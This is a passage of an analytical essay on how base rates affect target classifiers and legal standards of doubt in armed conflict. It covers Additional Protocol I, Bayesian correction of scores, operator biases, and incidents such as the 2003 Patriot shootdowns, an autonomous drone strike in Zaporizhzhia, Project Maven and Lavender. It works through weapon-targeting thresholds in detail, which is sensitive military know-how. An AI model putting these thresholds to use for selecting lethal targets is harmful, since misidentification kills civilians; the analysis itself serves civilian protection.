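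The researchers noticed the problem from the callback rate, which can be measured without labels. Only 73 of the 9,266 women in the 2023 study had screen-detected cancers, too few for a quick check of recall. Recall is similarly hard to check quickly in target recognition when military vehicles are rare.

*Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* reports a similar drift. The researchers set a threshold for 90 percent recall on each of four data sets and applied it to the other three, where recall ranged from 74 to 97 percent. Pure label shift would have left recall unchanged apart from chance. If the drift was real, the patients or images must have differed in other ways, and correcting for base rates alone would not have fixed the thresholds.

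### What test policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires "realistic" testing that provides "sufficient confidence" that a system will work as expected in realistic operational environments against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that an earlier version said "ensure", which was stricter. The 2023 directive also requires confidence that systems complete their engagements within a timeframe and geographic area. These provisions don't mention prevalence or the proportions of military and civilian objects.

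The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, calls realistic operational conditions the cornerstone of defensible testing. Its plan emphasizes joint operations and contested environments, such as those with cyber attacks or radio interference, but doesn't mention the mix of objects in describing realism either. "Realistic conditions" could include a realistic mix, but a trial with 50 tanks and 50 cars on real terrain could also pass as realistic.

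The policy may change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* refers to a pending update of the directive and recommends using it to tighten the definitions. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Coons and Reed, would set requirements for how the department reviews and verifies autonomous weapons and AI capabilities.

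Testers can close this gap by measuring the flag rate for each class on as many objects as a reliable estimate needs, calculating precision for a stated range of base rates, and reporting the lowest military share at which the requirement is met. This is more efficient than copying the expected mix in a trial. A trial with 1,000 objects in the district's proportions would include only 20 military vehicles, so a measured recall of 90 percent would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. Testers would still need field trials to check that each class looks the same there as it did in the test. Jatho and Kroll add that people and machines must be tested as one system, because a threshold that works for the software alone may not work once an operator acts on its flags.

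## Whether a base rate may count as evidence about one object

A classifier's threshold applies to every object it scores, but an attack is a decision about one object. If 2 percent of the objects in a district are military vehicles, that figure describes the district as a whole, while the law of armed conflict requires the attacker to judge the particular truck on the screen. It is disputed whether the 2 percent figure is evidence about that truck, and whether a figure of 60 percent would be.

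### The rules on doubt and verification

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines military objectives as objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage. Under article 52(3), if it is doubtful whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 50(1) has a similar rule for people.

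Article 52(3) is mainly about how people are using a house or a school. When a classifier is used, the doubt is more often about what the object is, for example whether it is a tank or a tractor. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects that the article does not name.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) applies more directly to a classifier. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one assessed. The duty concerns the attacker's effort, so an honest mistake after a proper check does not breach it.

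Sari stresses that the duty applies to a specific object. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that a detected object is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. He cites a 2009 appeal judgment in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges refused to infer whether attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place, and required a case-by-case assessment. A base rate is a fact about a zone, so this judgment is the most obvious legal obstacle to using one as evidence about a single object.

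The United States has not joined the protocol, but its armed forces follow the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual. Michael Schmitt's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) describes how the manual's rules changed. The 2015 edition denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Since 2023, decision-makers have had to presume that an object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates that it is a military objective. They may attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. A reliable traffic count for a district would seem to be part of the information available at the time.

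### How certain an attacker must be

The delegates who drafted Additional Protocol I did not settle how much doubt rules out an attack. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, quotes a 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), under which planners must call for more information if they have even slight doubt. Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The ICRC's 2009 guidance requires only the certainty that one can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, which is a lower standard than criminal trials use.

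Several states use a fixed standard. Sari reports that Norway's manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", while the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial". The United States adopted a policy of "near certainty" in 2013 for its counterterrorism strikes outside active battlefields.

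Of these standards, only Norway's corresponds to an obvious number, 50 percent. A corrected posterior can show whether an object meets it. In the district from the worked example, a flagged object's uncorrected probability of 88 percent would meet the standard, but its corrected probability of 41 percent does not. For the other standards, someone would first have to decide what percentage "reasonable" or "near" certainty means.

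Schmitt and Schauss reject fixed thresholds in favour of a sliding standard, under which an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They express this as a formula:

value of the desired effect × its probability > value of the unintended harm × its probability

The probability of the desired effect is the product of three factors: the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the probability that the attack destroys it, and the strength of the link between destroying it and the effect sought. The probability of unintended harm is the probability of misidentification times the probability that the attack destroys the object. If the attack is equally likely to destroy the object whether or not the identification is correct, and destroying the target would certainly achieve the effect, the formula depends only on the two identification probabilities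 and the values of the effect and the harm. It then works like the cost-based threshold in the previous section. If the effect and the harm have equal value, the attacker needs more than 50 percent confidence. If the effect is worth four times as much as the harm, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

The result depends heavily on which probabilities go into the formula. Schmitt and Schauss define misidentification as taking the target for military "when it is in fact a protected person or object". Read literally, this definition describes the classifier's false-alarm rate, which is 2 percent for civilian vehicles. Its counterpart is the classifier's recall, which is 90 percent. With these values, the attack would satisfy the formula as long as the harm was worth less than 45 times the effect.

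But they also call misidentification the reverse side of correct identification, which suggests they mean the probabilities for an object already flagged. In the district, a flagged object has a 41 percent chance of being military and the same chance of being civilian, so the attack passes only if the effect is worth more than the harm. This second reading suits the attacker's situation better. The two results differ by a factor of 45, which is the number of civilian vehicles for each military one.

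Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, also uses "rate of false positives" in both senses. He defines it as the rate at which non-targets are wrongly classified as targets, but his examples, such as two wrong classifications in ten, count errors among the objects already classified as targets. The difference matters legally because he argues that a precaution is feasible, and therefore required, when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Halving the classifier's false-alarm rate would remove 9 false flags on civilian vehicles in the district, but only 2 in the assembly area, where 200 of the 1,000 objects are civilian vehicles. If the military disadvantage is the same in both places, the measure could be required in the district but not in the assembly area.

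Two legal scholars whose proposals Schmitt and Schauss discuss also vary the standard with the circumstances. Geoffrey Corn borrows graduated standards from American constitutional law. An attacker would need only reasonable suspicion for military equipment, probable cause for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, and a preponderance of evidence for civilians thought to be taking part in the fighting. This is hard to apply to a classifier, because the standard depends on the category, which is what is in doubt. A tractor that the software mistook for a tank would get the weakest protection. Adil Haque, who writes about people rather than objects, sets a minimum that applies however valuable the target is. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and must be reliable enough to justify holding a belief at all.

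Others decline to put the standard into numbers. In an expert group's manual on air and missile warfare, the test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back. Schmitt and Schauss describe their own formula as a way of thinking about uncertainty and say nobody should apply it mechanically. A commander who accepts this view could still use a corrected posterior to check whether a belief is reasonable.

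Voss recommends asking of any intelligence how accurate it is, what supports it and what else could explain it, and gives the example of an image that could show either a missile support vehicle or a large civilian van. Base rates indicate which alternative explanation deserves the most attention. In the district, the leading alternative is civilian traffic, but among the objects that an earlier sensor singled out, where decoys were as common as civilian vehicles, it is a decoy. A low corrected posterior is also a reason to collect more information before deciding.

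### The argument for counting base rates

The case for using base rates in decisions about single objects has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rational confidence that an object is military must take account of how common military and civilian objects are where it was found.
2. The duty to hold fire in doubt depends on how confident the attacker can rationally be.
3. Therefore, an attacker who applies this duty must take base rates into account.

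Bayes' rule and the count in the worked example support the first premise. The classifier flags 44 objects in the district, of which 18 are military vehicles. A commander who is 88 percent confident that each one is a military vehicle will be wrong more often than right, and could know this in advance. An uncorrected score also includes base rates, the ones that the engineers chose for the training data.

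Court judgments and military manuals give the best support for the second premise. In the Galić case of 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that an attack on a person is unlawful when it is "not reasonable to believe" that the person is a combatant. The American manual also uses a standard of what is reasonable in the circumstances. It requires good faith as well, and a commander who had never thought about base rates could sincerely believe the 88 percent. But the first precaution on the manual's list, according to Sari, is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information. A commander who knows that the software assumes equal numbers of each class, and that nine tenths of the district's traffic is civilian, has a specific reason to doubt the 88 percent.

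Base rates must count if the duty depends on rational confidence, but they may not be enough if it also depends on something else, such as evidence about the particular object. Most of the objections below concern whether they are enough.

### 855 to 1 and 11 to 1

Suppose an attacker wants 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, that an object is a military vehicle rather than a civilian object. No treaty sets this figure, and the calculation leaves out decoys because the rules on doubt protect civilian objects. The district has 2 military vehicles for every 90 civilian objects, so the base-rate odds are 1 to 45. The object's appearance must be 19 × 45 = 855 times as likely for a military vehicle as for a civilian object. In an area with 60 military vehicles for every 35 civilian objects, about 11 times as likely (19 × 35 ÷ 60) is enough.

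The table gives the required ratio for other mixes and levels of confidence. A ratio below 1 means the object can look more like a civilian vehicle than a military one and still meet the standard.

| Military to civilian vehicles | More than 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 90 (the district) | 45 | 855 | 4,455 |
| 12 to 60 (the forest) | 5 | 95 | 495 |
| 50 to 50 | 1 | 19 | 99 |
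| 60 to 35 | 0.6 | 11 | 58 |
| 97 to 3 (a military column) | 0.03 | 0.6 | 3 |

A flag from the classifier in the worked example has a likelihood ratio of 45. After a flag, the odds that the object is military are even in the district, and the probability is between 50 and 95 percent in the forest and between 95 and 99 percent in the 60:35 area. To reach 95 percent in the district, the attacker would need a second observation that favours "military" by 19 to 1, for a combined ratio of 855. The two observations must not share the same errors, as a second picture of the same tractor from the same camera probably would. Sari reports that Denmark's manual asks for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of each other.

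The same correction therefore protects civilians in the district and reduces the evidence needed against them in the 60:35 area. If the likelihoods are accurate, images with a likelihood ratio of at least 855 are at least 855 times rarer among civilian vehicles than among military ones, so at most one civilian vehicle in 855 can produce such an image. With a required ratio of 11, the limit is one in 11.

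On average, at most about one of the district's 900 civilian vehicles would wrongly pass. If the 60:35 area has 600 military and 350 civilian vehicles, up to 32 civilian ones could pass. If these maximums are reached and every military vehicle also passes, about 5 percent of the passing objects are civilian in both places (1 of 21 and 32 of 632). Confidence in each decision is the same, but a civilian driver in the 60:35 area could face 77 times the risk of one in the district.

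### Judging people by where they are

The people in those 350 vehicles may live in the area or may have been unable to leave. It seems unfair to require less evidence against them because an army is nearby. The drafting history of Additional Protocol I gives this objection some support. According to Schmitt and Schauss, delegates debated an exception to the presumption of civilian use for objects in "contact zones" where the security of the armed forces required it. Supporters argued that without the exception, soldiers would face too much risk and would not respect the rule. The adopted text does not include the exception.

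One reply is that a single standard of evidence for all places would also be unfair. If attackers required a ratio of 11 everywhere, an object in the district that just met it would have only a 20 percent chance of being military. If they required 855 everywhere, they would miss many real military vehicles in places with hardly any civilians. The law also lets attackers consider location. A US naval handbook quoted by Schmitt and Schauss tells combatants to judge a civilian by behaviour, location and attire, among other information.

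The Milošević judgment rejects the character of a zone as a substitute for examining each incident, which would rule out attacking a vehicle merely because it was in a military area. It doesn't clearly rule out giving the area some weight alongside evidence about the vehicle, so it doesn't settle the matter. But the reply does not remove the 77-fold difference in risk. Anyone who thinks that each civilian is owed a minimum of protection, however many soldiers are nearby, needs a limit on the false-alarm rate as well as a standard of confidence.

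### Purely statistical evidence

In a well-known puzzle from the philosophy of law, only 30 of the 1,000 spectators in a stadium bought tickets, so a spectator picked at random has a 97 percent chance of having entered without paying. Most people would object if a court held that spectator liable on this figure alone, although they might accept the testimony of an eyewitness who is right less often. Many philosophers conclude that a high probability is not always enough to justify acting against someone.

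The military column in the table is a similar case. With 97 military and 3 civilian vehicles, an object reaches a 95 percent probability of being military even if its appearance favours "civilian" by 1.7 to 1. The base rate alone would justify attacking any of the 100 vehicles, including the three civilian ones.

Robert Nozick's account of knowledge offers one explanation of what is wrong with judging one object by a base rate. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2020) applies it to a soldier in a tank. On this account, a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Someone who believes that a vehicle is military because 97 of the 100 are would believe the same if it were one of the other three. A belief based on the classifier's output comes closer to meeting this condition, because the classifier flags only 2 percent of civilian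 vehicles.

Devitt compares hypothetical systems that need different grounds for acting. One acts only on knowledge, which restricts it to narrow tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles. Another, such as a delivery vehicle, acts on degrees of belief and accepts a very low risk of collision. A third, a drone, navigates on degrees of belief but must have knowledge before it uses lethal force. If the law required something like this for attacks, the argument's second premise would be incomplete, because high confidence would not be enough.

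Anyone who uses a classifier relies on statistical evidence, because a flag's likelihood ratio of 45 is a statistic from tests. Tracking cannot replace the base rate either. A flag tracks the facts equally well in the district and the assembly area, yet 41 percent of flags are right in the first and 98 percent in the second. A flag is also weaker evidence than the overall ratio suggests when the object may be a tractor, because the classifier flags 21 percent of tractors.

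The objection is strongest when a base rate is used as a reason to attack. If most vehicles in a district are civilian, there is good reason to doubt that a flagged vehicle is military, even though the base rate does not show that this one is civilian. A realistic possibility of error is enough reason to hold back, but an attack requires positive grounds about the particular object, which a base rate does not supply.

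### Estimates that may be wrong

A third objection is that nobody knows the base rates well enough to risk lives on them. If the district has between 1 and 3 military vehicles for every 90 civilian ones, the likelihood ratio needed for 95 percent confidence lies between 570 and 1,710. Confirming that a classifier reaches a ratio in that range would again take thousands of civilian vehicles without a single error.

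This uncertainty justifies caution in the district, but not ignoring base rates there, because the whole range is far above the ratio of 19 that equal numbers would imply. In a place with many military vehicles, an estimate of their share that is too high or out of date removes protection from civilian objects. If an attacker sets the required ratio at 11 for the 60:35 area and the mix then changes to 2:90, an object that just meets the requirement has a 20 percent chance of being military, down from 95 percent.

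The delay between setting a standard and applying it is at issue in a legal dispute about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that users must assess every possible strike before activating such a weapon, taking account of all reasonably foreseeable changes while it is active. Sari replies that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon has found a specific object. In his analysis, people decide in advance which categories are lawful targets and how certain a match must be, and the weapon applies those decisions to each object.

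A standard set as a fixed score would fail on both views when the mix changes. On the ICRC's view, the user would have to foresee the arrival of civilians, which is common in war. On Sari's view, the weapon would need a current estimate of the mix, and the earlier examples show how late such an estimate can be.

### The one-way rule

One response to these objections is to let base rates lower confidence that an object is military but never raise it. The rule needs a neutral starting point, usually equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. The attacker corrects the score as usual if military vehicles are rarer than civilian ones, and otherwise treats the two as equally common. For 95 percent confidence, the required ratio is still 855 in the district and never falls below 19 elsewhere.

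The rule is in keeping with article 52(3), under which doubt favours civilian status, although neither that article nor article 57 contains it. The rule is also supported by Haque's argument for demanding high certainty, which is that mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill.

In the 60:35 area, the one-way rule raises the required ratio from 11 to 19, which lowers the maximum number of civilian vehicles that can wrongly pass from 32 to 18 out of 350. The rule also limits the harm from outdated estimates. When the convoy of 200 civilian vehicles enters the assembly area, the software still uses a mix of 70 military vehicles to 20 civilian ones, so a ratio of 5.4 is enough for 95 percent confidence. Up to 37 convoy vehicles could then pass on average, compared with 11 under the one-way rule. The rule makes the most difference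 in the military column, where it restores the requirement that a vehicle must look military.

The protection is limited, because assuming equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles is not cautious for a civilian convoy. Under that assumption, a flagged vehicle in the convoy with a likelihood ratio of 45 would still get a 98 percent probability of being military. Only a correct, current base rate would show that the flag is false.

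The rule also produces inconsistent decisions. Suppose a vehicle in the 60:35 area has a ratio of 15, and one in an area with equal numbers has a ratio of 20. The first has a 96 percent chance of being military and the second 95 percent. Under the one-way rule, the first is assigned 94 percent and fails the standard, while the second passes. The attacker would then attack only the vehicle that is less likely to be military.

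In effect, the rule raises the standard of confidence from 95 to 97 percent in the 60:35 area and to 99.8 percent in the military column. Haque's asymmetry alone does not justify this increase, because a 95 percent standard already treats a wrongful attack as much worse than a missed target. The increase needs another reason, such as distrust of high estimates or a minimum level of protection for each civilian.

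The rule also requires separating base rates from evidence about the object, a distinction that probability theory does not make. Wolf gives a hypothetical example of classifying people as members of an armed group by ten indirect signs. Someone who has nine of the signs but not the tenth, which counts against membership, has a 90 percent chance of being a member. If the person also has the tenth sign, such as being female, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. The calculation is the same whether one calls that sign a feature of the person or a low base rate among women. Under the one-way rule, however, the label matters whenever a fact raises the probability, so an attacker who wanted to count a vehicle's presence near a barracks could record it as an observation of the vehicle.

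Choosing a narrower population has a similar effect. The earlier sensor's short list had 16 military vehicles and 45 civilian ones, so the required ratio for an object on the list is 53, compared with 855 for the district as a whole. Military vehicles are still the rarer class on the list, so this complies with the one-way rule, even though the base rate has raised confidence relative to the district-wide figure.

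A clearer version would leave the corrected probability alone and add a separate minimum for evidence about the object. For the vehicle with a ratio of 15, the display would correctly show 96 percent, but the attacker would still need a ratio of at least 19 to attack. Decisions would be the same as under the one-way rule, but the probabilities would stay calibrated, so people could still use them to estimate how many military vehicles are in an area. The minimum need not be 19, and those who set it would have to defend it openly instead of hiding it in the probability. This approach resembles Haque's two requirements, that the evidence must point clearly one way and be reliable enough to support a belief.

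Such a minimum would rule out attacks based only on a vehicle's appearance when pickup trucks look the same in civilian and military use. Their appearance has a ratio of 1, so an image of the truck alone would not meet the minimum even if 97 percent of the area's pickups were in military use. An attacker would have to let every pickup pass, including those carrying fighters, unless they could observe what the truck was carrying or doing. The ICRC considers objects that become military objectives through their use especially difficult for autonomous weapons, because recognizing them depends on such context.

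## How civilian objects come to be misidentified

Whatever standard of evidence an army adopts, an operator has to apply it to an image and a probability on a screen. In the district of 1,000 objects, the classifier wrongly flags 18 civilian vehicles. One might be a farmer's truck, shown with an 88 percent chance of being a military vehicle, and the operator has to decide whether to pass it on as a target. If the operator accepts every flag, all 18 drivers are in danger. Recognizing half of the vehicles as civilian would reduce that number to nine.

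Whether a civilian object is misidentified depends partly on the image and the time available, and partly on habits of judgement that psychologists have measured since the 1970s. Most of their experiments tested students, doctors or security screeners, so they are better evidence of which way people err than of how large the errors are in war.

### Ignoring the base rate

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge a case by the evidence about it and give too little weight to how common each possibility is. Tversky and Kahneman (1982), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, describe a taxi that hits someone at night in a city where 85 percent of taxis are green and 15 percent are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests show that the witness names either colour correctly 80 percent of the time. The chance that the taxi was blue is 12 in 29, or 41 percent, but most people answer 80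 percent. The correct figure happens to match the one for a flagged object in the district.

People did better when the base rate looked like a cause. When the taxi problem stated that green taxis were involved in 85 percent of accidents, the median answer fell to 60 percent. An operator might therefore give more weight to knowing that soldiers park in a certain village than to a traffic count showing that nine in ten vehicles are civilian.

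Professional training does not remove the error. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive has a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a 5 percent false-positive rate. Only 11 gave the right answer, about 2 percent, while 27 answered 95 percent.

An operator who neglects the base rate overestimates the probability that a flagged truck is military where most traffic is civilian, and underestimates it where most vehicles are military. An operator can make this mistake even without doing any reasoning, by taking the displayed 88 percent as that probability.

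People reason better with counts than with percentages. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that the share of correct answers rose from 16 to 46 percent when problems gave natural frequencies, such as "8 of every 10", though more than half of the answers were still wrong. A display could show that about 18 of every 44 flagged objects in this district are military vehicles, but it would need a current estimate of the mix of objects there.

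### Searching for something rare

People searching images for a kind of object miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when one in two pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. A later study by Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

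In further experiments, Wolfe's group traced the effect to the observers' threshold. The observers could tell the objects apart as well as before, but needed more evidence before they reported a rare one. This favours civilians when someone scans the district without software, because an observer who needs more evidence to report a military vehicle also makes fewer false reports.

When targets are common, the effect reverses. In *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria* (2010), Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98 percent of the pictures, and false alarms rose. They also varied the prevalence gradually over 1,000 pictures, and the observers' threshold followed it with a delay. An operator who has spent weeks watching the assembly area, where 70 percent of the objects are military vehicles, may therefore be more likely to mistake the first cars of a refugee convoy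 for military vehicles. The software's running estimate of the mix also lags behind such changes.

A classifier also affects which objects are rare among those a reviewer checks. In the assembly area, only four of the 644 objects it flags are civilian vehicles. A reviewer looking for mistakes that would endanger civilians may well overlook them, because they make up only 0.6 percent of the images. In the district, mistakes are common, with 26 of the 44 flags wrong, so the greater dangers are base-rate neglect and trust in the software.

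### Looking where the software points

Cueing software marks a place in the image for the observer to check. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target Cueing in Visual Search*, asked people to find military targets hidden in simulated terrain, with or without cues on a helmet-mounted or hand-held display. Cues helped them find the targets they expected but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones elsewhere in the scene. If the same happens with a flagged vehicle, an operator may overlook the people standing next to it, even if the vehicle is military.

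Wrong cues also change how people judge the marked object. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at all experience levels were correct about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct in 20 percent of cases and very experienced ones in 46 percent.

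Trust in an aid also depends on how people see it perform. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain that might contain a camouflaged soldier, along with an automated aid's verdict. The students trusted the aid at first, then distrusted even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Operators in the district would probably lose faith in the flags if they learned that most were wrong, but they can learn this only if someone establishes what the flagged objects were.

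Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

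The operator's look at the image is supposed to provide a second piece of evidence, and relying on the cue weakens it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator who could not see the flags would accept 95 percent of the flagged military vehicles and 5 percent of the flagged civilian ones as targets. Approval would then raise the odds that a vehicle is military from 1:1 to 19:1, and about one of the 18 civilian vehicles would be approved. If seeing the flag and the 88 percent raises the operator's acceptance rates to 98 and 80 percent, approval raises the odds only to about 1.2:1, and about 14 civilian vehicles are approved. The cue can also protect civilians, because an operator who trusts the software will pay little attention to the 882 civilian vehicles it leaves unflagged.

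### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A case from the invasion of Iraq involved both a wrong expectation about the mix of objects and an unexamined cue, although the victims were friendly aircrew rather than civilians. On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew followed the system's recommendation to fire and killed both airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also describes a battery shooting down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile. A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses concluded that the operator had approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

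The army had sent the batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which require fast and largely automatic responses. In the first 30 days there were nine missile attacks and 41,000 allied sorties. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described this as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. A system that recognized all nine attacks but misclassified one sortie in about 4,600 as a missile would produce as many false alarms as correct ones.

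The Board's figures cannot show how often the system misclassified aircraft, because many of the sorties probably never came within range of a Patriot radar, and a false classification that led to no shot may have gone unrecorded. Other failures also contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Its identification signal did not reach the battery, which was still waiting for its communications equipment. The planners expected the wrong base rate, and their expectations determined how much the crews relied on automation. The wrong base rate may also have affected the classification itself.

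The army later restricted attacks on aircraft to manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. According to Brookings, crews typically still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The system could therefore fire automatically on an aircraft that it misclassifies as a missile.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that software had chosen the drone's final target. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and sent no radio signals. Ukrainian experts examined the drones' small computers and found terrain images and code listing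 the kinds of object to attack.

This evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and specialists. The newspaper's reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made the computer in the photographs. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna does not prove that software chose the target, because a drone can also follow a programmed route. The code is therefore more important evidence. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed. UN and Red Cross officials declined to comment on the report the next day, according to Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit*.

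If the account is right, the operators sent the drone to the petrol station and left the software to find something it recognized there, probably propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, it hit the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there.

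The case is therefore not evidence of label shift, or of confusion between civilian and military objects. Propane tanks at a petrol station normally serve civilians, and a classifier that recognized them perfectly would still have steered the drone towards them, because such tanks had been put on the list. Rzeczpospolita, citing local services, reports that the Russian drones being tested around the city had also aimed at petrol stations and fuel pumps.

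Base rates could still matter for such weapons, because a drone that strays from the petrol station encounters a different mix of objects. Diagnosing this would require knowing the training proportions, how many drones were launched and what each one selected. The drone expert Vadym Kushnikov said the developers trained the software in virtual reality. If so, real tanks may also look different from the training images, a problem that class weights cannot correct.

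### Maven in Somalia and Syria

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, which records civilian harm, published an inquiry into its early use. The inquiry draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which dates the software's arrival in Somalia to December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the inquiry's main counts, which cover alleged American strikes.

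| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a difference of that size would occur about three times in ten even if the risk had stayed the same.

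The inquiry lists other causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

Amnesty International figures reported by SpaceWar show that strikes surged in April 2017, about eight months before Maven's reported arrival, and that there were 34 in the rest of that year. If Airwars' count is similar, about half of the 64 strikes in the "before" period took place under the looser rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules either.

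We cannot tell from the counts whether a change in base rates played a part. Looser rules would change the mix of objects that commanders considered attacking, and therefore the precision of any flag, but civilians can also die next to a correctly identified target. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the inquiry that Airwars published, Namir Shabibi writes that the developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. If that footage was typical, label shift might be a greater concern in Iraq and Syria, where Maven arrived in the same month.

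The figures for Maven's accuracy are just as hard to use. According to Manson's book, the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent. Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept does not apply these figures to Somalia. The figures could refer to recall, meaning the software missed most of the objects, which would not by itself put civilians at risk, or to precision, meaning most of its detections were wrong.

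The inquiry also covers an October 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, writes that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated the strike, but never released the results.

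On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The decision that the vehicle was hostile came later, and the published accounts give no score for it. Higher recall for vehicles brings more civilian vehicles to a commander's attention, and near a raid the commander may be tempted to treat a detected vehicle as a threat. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on how many of the vehicles on that road at night were hostile, and nobody has published an estimate.

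### Lavender's 10 percent

The same question about base rates applies to the reported 10 percent error rate of Lavender, an Israeli system that assesses people instead of objects. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. The 10 percent figure comes from Israeli intelligence officers whom Yuval Abraham quoted anonymously in +972 Magazine in April 2024. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

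An error rate of 10 percent could be a share of any of several groups. Suppose the system scored 500,000 adults, 30,000 of whom belonged to armed groups, and put 37,000 people on its list. Only the 37,000 figure comes from the reporting.

| The 10 percent is a share of | People wrongly on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list, who do not belong there | 3,700 | 90% |
| Members of armed groups, whom the system missed | 10,000 | 73% |
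| All people scored, whom it classified wrongly | 28,500 | 23% |
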